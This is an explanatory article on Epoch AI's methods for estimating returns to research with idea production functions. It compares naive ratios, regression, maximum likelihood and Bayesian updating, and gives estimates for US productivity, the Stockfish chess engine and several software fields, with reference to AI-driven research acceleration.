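# Epoch AI's Methods for Estimating Returns to Research

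## What is being estimated, and from which measurements

An idea production function is an equation that gives the rate of technical progress from the amount of research people are doing and the level of technology they have already reached. Economists who study long-run growth rely on these equations because new ideas drive growth in most of their models. It is hard to estimate from real data how much more progress follows when research effort doubles. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys the ways of doing so. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho all worked at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in artificial intelligence. They compared two established methods with two of their own and tried them on US productivity, the chess engine Stockfish and four other kinds of software. They particularly wanted figures for software because software research is probably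 the nearest available stand-in for AI research.

### The equation

The survey uses a law of motion that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the level of technology or efficiency that research raises, and the left side is the growth rate of A. I is the amount of research effort, which an analyst might count in people, money, papers or tests. θ is a constant that sets the overall pace, and the two exponents are the quantities of interest.

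λ (lambda) measures how strongly progress responds to more research at the same moment. With λ = 1, twice the researchers produce twice the growth rate. With λ = 0.5 they raise it by only about 41%, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes", and Sequeira and Neves found a fairly strong effect of this kind when they pooled earlier estimates in 2020.

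β (beta) measures how fast further proportional progress gets harder as A rises. Hold research effort fixed and let A double: with β = 1 the growth rate halves, and with β = 2 it falls to a quarter. With β = 0 nothing gets harder, and a research staff of constant size yields exponential growth for ever, as in Paul Romer's growth model of 1990. A negative β would mean that each advance makes the next one easier.

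The ratio of the two, r = λ/β, is the returns to research. Its meaning is clearest in steady growth, where A and I each grow at a constant percentage rate, g_A and g_I. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. But A^(−β) shrinks at the rate β × g_A while I^λ grows at the rate λ × g_I, and the product can only stand still if the two rates cancel:

λ × g_I = β × g_A, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A/g_I

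r is the number of doublings of A that come with each doubling of research input. If λ = 1 and β = 2, r is one half, and research effort must double twice for technology to double once. In the long run, a permanent doubling of research effort makes A 2^r times as high as it would otherwise have been, or about 41% higher when r is one half.

Where better technology itself supplies more research effort, as when AI systems do AI research, an r above one can mean accelerating progress and an r below one slowing progress, a case worked through in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*

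The law suits a measure A only if exponentially growing effort should eventually produce exponential growth in A. For some measures of performance X, it may not be obvious whether to use X, its logarithm or its exponential as A. Even replacing X with X² doubles the growth rate of A, and so doubles r. A value of r therefore applies only to a particular pair of measures, and values from different fields are comparable only if their measures are.

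### Choosing the input series

A count of researchers leaves out everything else that affects A, such as discoveries in neighbouring fields and better instruments. In software, the computing power used for experiments has grown alongside the number of researchers and probably contributes to progress too.

Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, measured one such omission. In the United States between 1968 and 2019, the stock of research capital (laboratories, equipment, computers) grew by 3.4% a year and the number of researchers by 2.1%. Counting only researchers therefore understates the growth of research effort, and simply dividing growth rates then overstates r. They also estimated that equipment and researchers substitute poorly for each other, with an elasticity of 0.7 to 0.8. An elasticity below one means that a shortage of either limits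 research output. When they included equipment and used patent applications as the output, they no longer found a downward trend in research productivity. They interpret this to mean that research slowed because researchers lacked equipment, not because ideas were getting harder to find, as a high β would imply.

Estimating r also requires deciding whose work counts toward I, the research input. For chess engines, this could be the people working on the leading engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. Erdil and colleagues point out that in a young field the narrow measure often grows much faster, because it starts from almost nothing. Suppose the narrow group grows by 25% a year, the broad one by 5%, and the efficiency of the engines by 20%. The same progress then gives an r of 0.8 on the narrow measure and 4 on the broad one.

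Spending is also an imperfect measure of research input, because when a country already spends heavily on research, doubling the budget partly just raises researchers' wages. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020), which supplied much of the survey's data, divides spending by wages to get an effective number of researchers, but this still treats the latest recruit as equal to the average one.

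Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that new recruits to research are less able, on average, than existing researchers. The share of the US labour force in research has roughly tripled since the 1960s, mostly because many more people go to college. Using earnings data, they estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017. Part of their evidence is that people who left research had been earning less than those who stayed, which suggests that marginal researchers were less able than average.

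Ekerdt and Wu set λ to one, and in their model long-run growth in A equals r times the growth of the labour force. When they allow for falling ability among recruits, predicted growth is 1.85 times as high, so r must be 1.85 times as high too. They infer ability from pay, using a model of career choice, so the direction of the correction is more reliable than its exact size. If recruits did become less able, effective effort grew more slowly than the headcount, and earlier estimates of r were too low.

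Patent filings are another possible measure of research effort, but they also depend on patent law. If a reform makes filing easier, the number of filings jumps even though nobody is doing more research. The jump has no effect on A, so the estimate of λ is close to zero.

Erdil and colleagues think it is often futile to choose I by testing every candidate and keeping the one that best explains the path of A. It is common for no candidate to improve on the assumption that λ = 0, which means that measured effort has no effect on progress. Researchers then have to choose by judgement, and sometimes they cannot. Bloom and colleagues had a good long series for the falling price of light, but they dropped the case because electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed and they could not work out which research to count.

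### Choosing the output series

A is harder to measure because nobody observes it. For a whole economy, the usual measure is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic output that labour and capital don't account for. Bosworth and Collins (2008), for example, split growth in output per worker into contributions from capital per worker and education, plus a "residual measure" that they assign to TFP. Any error in the other terms ends up in the residual. Erdil (2023) points out in *Is Chinese Total Factor Productivity Lower Today Than It Was in 1956?* that a country's TFP is defined only relative to a model.

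That article started from an absurd result in the Penn World Table, a widely used set of international accounts, which put China's TFP lower in 2019 than in 1956. Erdil traced this partly to the table's treatment of schooling, which implied that each extra year of education raises output by about 11%. He thought this far too high, since degrees also go to people who were already able and serve partly as signals to employers. The more growth is attributed to education, the less is left for TFP. He also objected that the table attributed all non-labour income to capital and made no allowance for farmland. When he dropped the schooling adjustment and made a crude correction for land, the estimate for Chinese TFP since 1970 changed from flat to a 2.36-fold rise.

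The GDP figures are also disputed. The survey compares two estimates of China's TFP growth from 1978 to 2004. Bosworth and Collins used official Chinese GDP and found TFP growth of 3.6% a year. Feenstra, Inklaar and Timmer, who now oversee the Penn World Table, found about zero using a series with higher Chinese output in 1978 and therefore less growth afterwards. Erdil put GDP growth over the period at roughly 6% a year in the Penn World Table and 9.2% in World Bank data. Because TFP growth is calculated as a residual, a gap like that directly changes the estimate.

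The two sides have since converged, mainly because the Penn World Table adopted China's official series rather than because anyone learned more about Chinese technology. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre announced the change in *Penn World Table version 11.0 is published* (2025). The new index, which the US data service FRED publishes as *Total Factor Productivity at Constant National Prices for China* (2026), rises by about 3.2% a year from 1978 to 2004. According to The Economist's *Xi Jinping's focus on total factor productivity reshapes China economy*, the change turned a decline in the index from 2009 to 2019 into growth of 2.3% a year, while the input figures hardly moved. Robert Inklaar, who helps produce the table, gave the magazine several reasons for the change. They included that the older series assumed no growth in output per worker in services such as education and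 health care, and that researchers stop using a database whose numbers they cannot trace to familiar sources.

Much smaller disagreements can substantially change an estimate of r. If research inputs grow by 5% a year, r is 0.2 when TFP grows by 1% a year and 0.4 when it grows by 2%. American data are less contested than Chinese data, but they could still contain an error that large. Growiec and colleagues cite work by Baqaee and Farhi, who attributed about half of US TFP growth between 1997 and 2015 to market share moving towards firms with high markups. An economist who accepts that finding and attributes only the other half to research would halve the estimate of r.

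Software efficiency, the measure that matters most for AI, is a residual of the same kind. It is the reduction in the computation (or data) a program needs to reach the same performance as before. This reduction usually varies with the size of the problem and with the task. An algorithm that sorts n items in about n × log₂ n steps instead of n² reduces the number of steps by a factor of about 100 for a thousand items and 50,000 for a million. Similarly, the computation needed to pass a narrow benchmark may fall sharply while the computation needed for a broad one barely changes.

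Researchers have estimated efficiency gains in two ways. Hernandez and Brown (2020) chose one benchmark and one score, then tracked how the computation needed to reach that score fell. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a model that predicts performance from resources and used it to estimate an average efficiency gain. The chosen benchmark may be unrepresentative, and the average depends on the model's simplifying assumptions. Erdil and colleagues find neither approach satisfactory, but they use such figures because they would otherwise have none.

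Research output can also be measured in patents, which are easy to count. Growiec and colleagues chose them partly because TFP sometimes falls, which the output of research should never do. In their US data, patents in force grew by 2.4% a year and researchers by 2.1%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 1.15. Bloom and colleagues, who used TFP for the same economy over a longer period, got about 0.3. Some of that gap may simply reflect firms' growing readiness to patent what they invent.

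Earlier estimates, most of them from patent data, also disagree with each other. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) collected a number of them in a table in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*. Their γ is λ here, and their θ is the exponent on A in an equation for the absolute increase dA/dt, so β equals one minus their θ. In this notation, λ ranges from 0.10 to 0.85 and β from 0.98 to −0.44, though many of the studies report no β. The spread is wide even within a single set of regressions by Porter and Stern, where λ lies between 0.30 and 0.85 and β between 0.10 and 0.98. The table gives ranges rather than matched pairs of λ and β, but combining the extremes of Porter and Stern's ranges would allow any r from 0.3 to 8.5.

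Porter and Stern (2000), in *Measuring the "Ideas" Production Function*, concluded that a country's research productivity rises in proportion to its existing stock of ideas. This implies a β of zero, so r has no finite value. They also found only a weak link between the production of patented ideas and overall productivity growth, so a β estimated from patents may be a poor estimate of the β for TFP.

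## Four ways to estimate the returns, and how each goes wrong

An analyst who has good measures of A and I still has to find λ, β and θ, or at least the ratio r. Erdil and colleagues compare four methods, which differ mainly in how much data they need and how they treat luck.

All four start from the Jones law of motion, and it helps to solve it first. Multiplying both sides by A^β turns the left side into A^(β−1) × dA/dt, which is the rate of change of A^β divided by β. Adding up the changes between two dates, t₁ and t₂, then gives

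A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = βθ × ∫ I(t)^λ dt, integrating from t₁ to t₂

So A^β rises in proportion to accumulated research, where each moment's effort counts as I^λ.

Each pair of successive values of A gives one equation, provided the analyst knows the path of I in between. Estimating the three unknowns, λ, β and θ, therefore takes at least three intervals, or four values of A, even if progress follows the law exactly. Real progress is also partly random, and the typical size of the random part is a fourth unknown, which raises the minimum to four intervals, or five values of A. With only three intervals, the analyst could usually choose λ, β and θ to fit the data perfectly, and would then have no errors from which to estimate the size of the random part. Many fields of software fall short of this minimum, because researchers have published only one figure for the average gain over a decade or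 two.

### Dividing the growth rates

The naive ratio uses only the average growth rates of A and I. It equals r when growth is steady, but can be badly wrong otherwise.

Take a field where λ and β are both 0.5, so that the true r is 1. Set θ to 1, let A and I both start at 1, and let inputs grow at a continuous 10% a year. After four years the solved equation gives

A(4)^0.5 = 1 + 0.5 × ∫ e^(0.05t) dt ≈ 1 + 0.5 × 4.43 ≈ 3.21

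so A is about 10.3. Its average continuous growth rate is ln(10.3)/4, or about 58% a year. Dividing by 10% gives a naive ratio of about 5.8, nearly six times the true r.

The ratio is too high because this field starts far from steady growth. A grows at 100% a year at first, while the steady rate is 10%. Growth slows to 38% a year by the end of year four and 15% by year 20, and an analyst who measured from year 40 to year 44 would get a ratio of 1.1. The ratio can also be too low. With θ at 0.01 instead of 1, A grows by only about 1% a year at first, and the four-year ratio is 0.11. An analyst could see that growth was changing from yearly data, but not from a single average over the whole period.

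Erdil and colleagues show that the ratio also approaches r without steady growth if inputs keep rising and λ is large, because the most recent effort then dominates the integral. In the example, setting both λ and β to 5 lowers the ratio from 5.8 to 2.1. But analysts who resort to the naive ratio seldom know λ.

If the analyst does know λ, three values of A are enough to find β. The analyst writes the solved equation for two periods with the same starting date and divides one by the other, which removes θ and leaves β as the only unknown. In the example, A is 4.2 after two years and 10.3 after four, so an analyst who knew that λ was 0.5 would get a β of exactly 0.5.

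Bloom and colleagues also took λ as given, but they approximated β by measuring how far growth per unit of research fell as A rose. For example, keeping the density of computer chips doubling on its usual schedule now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. With λ = 1, growth per researcher has fallen by the same factor. Dividing the logarithm of that fall by the logarithm of the rise in density gives β. Erdil and colleagues estimate that this shortcut introduces a bias of only a few percent for US productivity, but they advise against it because the solved equation makes it unnecessary.

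The naive ratio is still used for AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use it in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* because algorithmic progress has been fairly steady so far. They do not expect it to hold if AI systems speed up AI research enough to disrupt that steady growth. They extend the ratio to several inputs by weighting the growth of researchers, experimental computing and the computing that runs AI researchers by each one's share of spending, which is correct if laboratories buy the cheapest mix for the research they want. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also assumes constant growth over the historical period he uses.

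### Log-linear regression

Taking logarithms of the Jones law turns it into a linear relationship. Analysts observe growth over intervals and not at single instants, so the version they can fit is approximate:

log[ log(A(t₂)/A(t₁)) / (t₂ − t₁) ] ≈ log θ − β × log A(t₁) + λ × log Ī + ε

The left side is the logarithm of the average growth rate over the interval, Ī is the average research input, and ε is an error term. Ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a line to data, estimates λ and β separately. The approximation is good if the intervals are short enough that neither A nor I changes much within an interval.

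The method fails when A stays constant or falls, because zero and negative growth rates have no logarithm. Years of very slow growth also cause trouble, because the logarithm magnifies small differences near zero. Growth rates of 0.01% and 1% are less than one percentage point apart, but their logarithms differ by 4.6. A tiny measurement error in a slow year can therefore move the whole line.

Longer intervals would smooth over the years when A falls, but A and I would then change too much within each interval. Dropping those years would bias the sample toward lucky ones. TFP does sometimes fall, so this problem rules the method out for much economic data.

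Using patents avoids the difficulty, since the number of new patents in a year is never negative. Pessoa (2005), in *"Ideas" driven growth*, estimated an idea production function from US patents granted to residents of OECD countries. He found increasing returns to ideas and researchers together, but decreasing returns to each alone. In the notation used here, the exponents 1 − β and λ add up to more than one, so r is above one for patents.

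### Maximum likelihood

Accounting for a falling A requires an explicit model of luck, so Erdil and colleagues add one to the solved equation. They treat the integral of I^λ as a clock that runs faster when more research is under way, and let A^β move partly at random as the clock advances.

Drift is the average upward movement, and it plays the role of θ. Noise is continual small movement in both directions. Because much of it cancels out over time, its typical size grows only with the square root of the time on the clock. Quadrupling the research therefore quadruples the drift but only doubles the noise. Together, they can describe a series that mostly rises and sometimes dips.

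Software efficiency also improves in jumps, as Stockfish did in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. Such a jump is almost impossible under normally distributed noise. An analyst who assumes normal noise may get biased estimates of λ and β, because the fitting procedure will distort them to make the jump less improbable.

Erdil and colleagues therefore use Lévy processes, in which changes over separate stretches of equal length are independent draws from the same distribution and can include jumps. For software they choose the stable kind, in which the sum of several draws has a distribution of the same shape as a single draw. A parameter α, between 0 and 2, sets how common extreme draws are. The distribution is normal at α = 2 and has heavier tails at lower values, including α = 1, which gives the Cauchy distribution. The chance of a draw more than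 ten units above the centre is about 3% under the standard Cauchy distribution and about one in 10²³ under the standard normal.

Once the analyst has chosen a random law, any set of parameters gives a probability density for each value of A, given the previous value. The analyst multiplies these densities together and uses a computer to search for the parameters that maximize the product.

The result depends on whether each piece of research has its own luck or all the research done at the same moment shares the same luck. Suppose a field doubles its effective research, I^λ, for a year, which also doubles average progress. With separate luck, good and bad luck partly cancel, so normally distributed noise grows by only 41%. With shared luck, the noise doubles. Busy years therefore give a clearer signal than quiet ones only if luck is separate. As a result, maximum likelihood weights the same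 years differently in the two cases and produces different estimates of λ, β and r. Erdil and colleagues report that the differences are substantial in practice. Theory gives little guidance on which form is right, so they would use the data to choose between them where there is enough.

They also consider noise whose size depends on A. Without such a link, a run of bad luck could carry A^β below zero, where A has no meaning. One version, a Feller diffusion, has drift and noise but no jumps, and its noise shrinks as A^β approaches zero. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, used a model of this kind for world economic output since 10,000 BCE, with data points 5,000 years apart at the start and nine years apart at the end. The model has an exact solution for the probability of any later value given an earlier one, however long the gap, so it is also useful for software fields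 with only a start and an end point.

Maximum likelihood makes the best use of plentiful data if the random law is right. If the law is wrong, the estimates may miss the true values even with unlimited data. Erdil and colleagues suggest running the simpler regression first as a benchmark where A allows it, and they sometimes prefer the regression when the right model is very uncertain.

### Bayesian updating

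When there are too few observations for maximum likelihood, an analyst can start with a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters that reflects what is plausible before seeing the data. The analyst then uses Bayes' rule to multiply the prior by the likelihood of the data, which raises the probability of parameter values that predicted the data well. This works even with fewer observations than parameters.

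Erdil and colleagues recommend vague priors, and for λ and β they use the half-Cauchy distribution, the positive half of the Cauchy. Each prior has a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.078 to 12.7. Since r is the ratio of these two parameters, its prior is vaguer still, with the same median but a 90% interval from 0.027 to 37.5. They warn against narrowing a prior to match beliefs that came from the same data, because the analyst would then count that evidence twice.

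One data point can narrow this range a great deal. Suppose that inputs grew by 10% a year and efficiency by 15% over a decade. An r of 20 or 0.05 would usually have produced very different growth, so this observation shifts probability from those values towards values near 1.5. But it barely narrows the ranges for λ and β individually, since λ = 3 and β = 2 would fit about as well as λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4. It also doesn't show whether progress sped up or slowed down within the decade, or whether research effort had any effect on progress.

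Some of what we seem to learn from the data comes from the prior. Erdil and colleagues chose their prior for θ so that A and I would typically both grow exponentially from the start. A field that begins at ten times its steady growth rate, as in the worked example, is fairly unlikely under that prior. So when the Bayesian median is close to the naive ratio, that is partly because both methods rely on steady growth. Erdil and colleagues also found that when progress is slow, the update tends to lower r, although a low θ could explain the same data.

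No one can test the fit either, because the model has several parameters and some combination of their values will always match a single observation. Roodman had a series of world output figures, so he could fit his model to the data up to each date and check the next value against its predictions. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, and the values since 1990 were low. He concluded that the model could not fully accommodate an event as large and sudden as the industrial revolution. A single growth figure for software does not allow this check, so a 90% interval for r covers uncertainty about the parameters but not about whether the law holds.

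Erdil and colleagues still prefer this method to the naive ratio, which relies on the same law and gives no range. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, later applied the Bayesian method to language models because they too had only an average trend. They had to assume that software had improved at a constant rate, though they thought reasoning models might have sped up progress.

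### When inputs and outputs rise together

Choosing a different one of the four methods doesn't help much if A and I rise in step. Suppose research effort grows steadily by 4% a year and A by 2%. Then r is 0.5, but λ = 0.5 with β = 1 fits exactly as well as λ = 2 with β = 4, given a suitable θ. However, if research effort suddenly doubled, the growth rate of A would immediately rise by 41% with the first pair and quadruple with the second.

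Statisticians call this collinearity. Real data are rarely perfectly collinear, and the loss of precision depends on ρ, the correlation between log A and log I. For estimating λ and β separately, n observations are only about as informative as n(1 − ρ²) uncorrelated ones. A correlation of 0.9 reduces the effective sample to 19%, so 50 years of data are equivalent to fewer than ten, and a correlation of 0.99 reduces them to about one. The analyst needs a period in which effort changed sharply and A did not, such as a sudden budget cut, rather than more years of smooth growth.

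The ratio r can be accurate even when λ and β are not, because a fit that overstates one also overstates the other. This works only if the data rule out values of β near zero, since dividing by a number that might be zero gives a ratio with no upper limit. Ho and Whitfill point out that earlier estimates put λ above one, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. They call this unrealistic and attribute it to limited data, but they hope that r can still be estimated reasonably well. Tadepalli does not try to separate the exponents. The level of technology in his model has no natural units, so he states his conditions for accelerating growth entirely in ratios that the data can identify.

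However, using a ratio does not correct for an omitted input that grew at the same time, and this omission can make r too high. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), existing estimates of r for AI come from years when computing power grew rapidly alongside software research. Some of the measured software progress may have depended on that growth. For example, the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, brings much larger gains when developers train with a lot of computing power than when they train with little.

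### When promising fields attract effort

All four methods treat research effort as a cause of progress, but progress also affects effort. The estimate of λ is too high if developers move into a field because it looks promising, since progress in those years would have been fast anyway. It is too low if they work harder because progress has stalled. Economists call this problem endogeneity, and the direction of the bias depends on how people choose what to work on.

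The usual remedy is an instrument, a variable that affects the rate of progress only by changing research effort. For example, a cut in electricity prices might lead volunteers to donate more computer time to testing a chess engine. If electricity prices affect the engine in no other way, an analyst can estimate how progress responds to the changes in testing that prices cause. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument but found no usable one. They wanted plentiful data and an assumption clearly more plausible than assuming that effort does not respond to a field's prospects. Instruments also tend to make estimates noisier, so even a valid one might not have helped with a short data series.

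Data on many countries let economists compare cases, which data on a single software project do not. Luintel and Khan, in *Heterogeneous Ideas Production and Endogenous Growth*, tried to correct for endogeneity using patents from 19 OECD countries. They found that the existing stock of ideas helps to produce new ones, but by different amounts in different countries, so a single β for all of them would be an average over unlike cases.

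Random assignment would solve the problem more cleanly, because promising projects would be no more likely than others to receive extra resources. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI laboratories randomise both labour and computing between teams. Since that would be expensive, they also suggest using AI labour in place of human labour. A still cheaper option they suggest is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff or twice the computing. Ho and Whitfill caution that only a few organisations could afford tests at the scale of the largest models. A short experiment would mainly measure λ, the response to more effort at a given level of technology. Estimating β requires measuring how that response changes as A rises, which takes a longer experiment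 or repeated ones.

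## What the methods found for the US economy, chess and other software

Erdil and colleagues applied the methods to historical records because they had no randomised experiments. The records consisted of 66 yearly changes in US productivity, 255 measurements of the chess engine Stockfish, and one average growth figure for each of four other kinds of software.

### US productivity, 1948 to 2014

The American data come from Bloom and colleagues, who use TFP as A. They measure I as national investment in intellectual property divided by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This investment is mostly research and development but also includes software, books and films. In their 2017 working paper, this measure of research effort rises 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while TFP growth falls by somewhat less than half. They calculate that the United States has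 to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

To calculate r, they set λ to one. They argue that wages already correct for less talented recruits, who earn less and so add less to the total. They also expect duplication of work to matter less when research expands gradually, and note that economists have not agreed on any other value. Their published estimate of β is 3.1, which makes r about 0.32. From 1948 to 2014, TFP grew by 1.41% a year and research by 5.15%, which gives a similar naive ratio of 0.27.

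Erdil and colleagues fitted the same data without fixing λ. TFP fell between 1976 and 1983, which ruled out log-linear regression, so they used maximum likelihood with normally distributed noise. Their best fit gives β = 5.42, λ = 1.33 and r = 0.245, with standard errors of 2.51 for β and 0.82 for λ, so neither exponent is estimated precisely. Research and TFP rose so closely together, with a correlation of 0.974, that the 66 observations provide only as much information as about three would for separating their effects.

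Erdil and colleagues estimated the standard error of r by bootstrapping, which means refitting the model to many artificial versions of the data and seeing how much the answers vary. Over 100 refits it came to 17.4, about 70 times the estimate of r itself. The estimate of β is only about two standard errors above zero, so an occasional refit gives a β very close to zero and therefore an enormous r. In theory the standard error is infinite, and the figure of 17.4 depends on the particular refits used.

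In six of the 100 refits λ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. These six also made the estimate of r imprecise, because λ and β tend to be low together. Without them, the median r is 0.251, with a standard error of 0.056. The data therefore give a fairly precise estimate of r if we assume that λ is positive, but barely constrain it otherwise.

The data offer little support for the assumption. Erdil and colleagues ran a likelihood ratio test, which compares how well the model fits when λ is free and when it is zero. The p-value was 0.13, meaning that if research had no effect, chance alone would improve the fit at least this much about 13% of the time. The six negative values in 100 refits suggest a probability nearer 6%. The two results are compatible because the likelihood ratio test also counts improvements from a negative λ, which roughly doubles the probability.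 Neither is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Erdil and colleagues conclude that the data provide only weak evidence that measured research affects TFP at all. They think a reader who doubts this effect has little reason to trust the figure of 0.32, and could reasonably reject even the broader claim that ideas are getting harder to find.

However, the test had little chance of detecting an effect. With a standard error of about 0.8, the estimate would usually fail to reach significance even if the true λ were one. The best estimate is closer to two than to zero. This series therefore cannot settle whether research has an effect, which is a much weaker finding than that research does nothing.

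### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In 2021, Alexey Guzey and several co-authors argued that the findings of Bloom and colleagues would not hold under reasonable changes to the measure of research, especially for Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. They also objected to any use of TFP as a measure of innovation. Erdil and colleagues think their result strengthens the first criticism, since a good fit would have been some evidence that Bloom and colleagues had chosen the right measure of research.

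Robustness checks by Bloom and colleagues show how much the results depend on how research is measured. Their 18-fold fall in research productivity for Moore's law becomes 8-fold if they count only the share of each firm's research that its patents tie to semiconductors, and 352-fold if they apply that narrow measure to Intel and AMD alone. Dividing the 35% annual growth in chip density by the growth of each research series gives values of r from 2.6 to 7.3. Research productivity for chips falls in every version. For cotton yields, one version of the calculation gives a β of 2.5, but the other gives −0.9, which would mean that progress was getting easier.

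The case for a positive λ therefore has to come from outside the TFP series. A negative value is very hard to believe. Zero is a little easier to believe for this measure, since American firms also benefit from foreign research and spending on films probably does little for productivity. But it would still mean that a 23-fold increase in research effort had made no difference.

Data on individual firms give some independent support. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) linked patents to US Census records for private firms from 1977 to 2021. A 10% rise in a firm's research spending went with about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and 4.6% more by the 2010s. Comparing each firm with itself over time removes permanent differences between firms, but a good year could still raise both spending and patents, so the figures don't prove that the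 spending produced the patents. They also describe a single firm's spending, while λ refers to the whole country's.

Fort and colleagues mainly dispute the claim that β is high. They object that Bloom and colleagues infer the growth of ideas from productivity growth, assuming that the two move one-for-one, and so attribute any fall in growth per researcher to ideas becoming scarcer. Fort and colleagues separately examine how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth, and find that neither relationship has weakened. Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Among publicly traded firms they fell, which may be why earlier studies that relied on those firms found a decline.

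The second link seems to have strengthened. In the first five years, a firm whose patent stock grew 10 percentage points faster had 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker. By 2012 to 2017, the difference was 3.7 points. But the growth that patenting firms had in common, which their own patents did not explain, declined after the early 2000s. Fort and colleagues suggest that knowledge may now spread less easily between firms.

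If they are right, an r estimated from TFP combines the returns to research with everything else that slows growth, and the r for ideas alone is probably higher than 0.32. Bloom and colleagues partly anticipated this. They define an idea as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage, and concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

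But the patent evidence does not show that β is zero. A count of new patents corresponds to dA/dt, the absolute increase in A, and multiplying the Jones law of motion by A gives

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × I^λ

If λ and β both equal one, A drops out of the right side of the equation. Patents per unit of research then stay constant, but r is only one, and a constant research staff produces ever slower percentage growth. A moderate rise in patents per dollar is consistent with a β somewhat below one. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that a larger flow of patents need not mean faster growth in the stock, and that many ideas are never patented.

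Other economists have reached similar conclusions for parts of the economy. In *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), Ando, Bessen and Wang find that the response of TFP to research spending rose sharply in US manufacturing between 1976 and 2018. They attribute weak overall growth to firms' research losing its value sooner than it used to, partly because of stronger rivalry over technology. In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find* (2022), Alston and Pardey accept that agricultural research has grown much faster than agricultural productivity but deny that research has become less productive.

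These studies don't change the fact that American research effort grew three to four times as fast as TFP after the war. An r of 0.25 to 0.32 summarizes that record well. Using it to predict what would happen if research effort suddenly multiplied requires assuming that research drove the growth and that whatever else held growth back would continue to do so.

### Stockfish

Stockfish is a free, open-source chess program, and its developers keep unusually complete records. They estimate how much each new version gains in Elo, the rating system that chess players use to predict results. They also know how much stronger the program becomes when it has more time to think. Erdil and colleagues combined the two to convert each gain in rating into an equivalent saving in computation:

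efficiency multiplier = exp(Elo gain / 142.987)

On this scale, about 99 Elo points are equivalent to one doubling of computation. The measure of research effort, I, was the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the distributed system the project uses to test proposed changes. This gave daily data on research effort, alongside 255 observations of efficiency.

They again used maximum likelihood, but with stable Lévy noise that allows upward jumps, because of the leap in 2020. The estimates are far more precise than those for the US economy:

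| | US productivity | Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| β (standard error) | 5.42 (2.51) | 0.476 (0.066) |
| λ (standard error) | 1.33 (0.82) | 0.392 (0.079) |
| r (standard error) | 0.245 (17.4, or 0.056 if λ > 0) | 0.825 (0.15) |
| Naive ratio | 0.27 | 2.4 |
| p-value for λ = 0 | 0.13 | 0.004 |

The estimates improved mainly because testing went up and down while efficiency mostly rose, so the two series are much less correlated. Having more observations also helped. According to these estimates, doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by about 31%, and each doubling of efficiency slows it by about 28%.

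Dividing Stockfish's efficiency growth of 55% a year by its testing growth of 23% gives 2.4, almost three times the fitted r of 0.825. The fitted model implies that Stockfish was far from steady growth, so this ratio is a misleading estimate of r. If testing kept growing by 23% a year, efficiency growth would eventually settle at about 0.825 × 23%, or 19% a year.

The p-value of 0.004 is reasonable evidence that testing contributes to progress. Erdil and colleagues checked this result by fitting two models to the first 80% of the data, one with λ free and one with λ set to zero, and comparing how well they predicted the rest. The model with λ free did better by 2.79 nats. A nat is the unit of log-likelihood when the logarithms are natural, so the remaining data were e^2.79, or about 16, times as probable under that model, which is a modest advantage. The researchers chose the 80% split so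 that the fitting data would include the 2020 jump. Otherwise, both models would have given large jumps almost no probability, and the comparison would have depended on which one happened to give the 2020 jump slightly more.

Even under the fitted model, a jump like the one in 2020 is rare. Erdil and colleagues warn that adding control variables or changing the specification could overturn the finding that testing matters. They also could not correct for endogeneity.

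The estimate of r also depends on the Elo conversion, and the standard error of 0.15 does not include uncertainty in that conversion. If a doubling of computation were worth 80 Elo points instead of 99, the same improvement in play would amount to more doublings of efficiency, and r would rise from 0.825 to about 1.02. The statistical error alone means the data cannot rule out an r above one. Stockfish is still the best case in the survey, and in the accompanying post Epoch AI gives it more weight than the four other kinds of software.

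### Four fields with one growth figure each

For those four, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years:

- Computer vision: the efficiency with which programs learn to recognise images, from 2012 to 2022.
- Reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error: how little practice they need, from 2015 to 2019.
- SAT solvers, which search for a way to make a logical formula true: speed, from 1997 to 2018.
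- Linear programming, which finds the best solution to a problem with linear constraints: speed, from 1998 to 2018.

They measured research effort by counting the people who had published on each subject, using OpenAlex, a database of academic papers. They then used the one observation to update the vague priors described earlier, with a model that has noise but no jumps.

| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Naive ratio | Median r | 90% interval for r |
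|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

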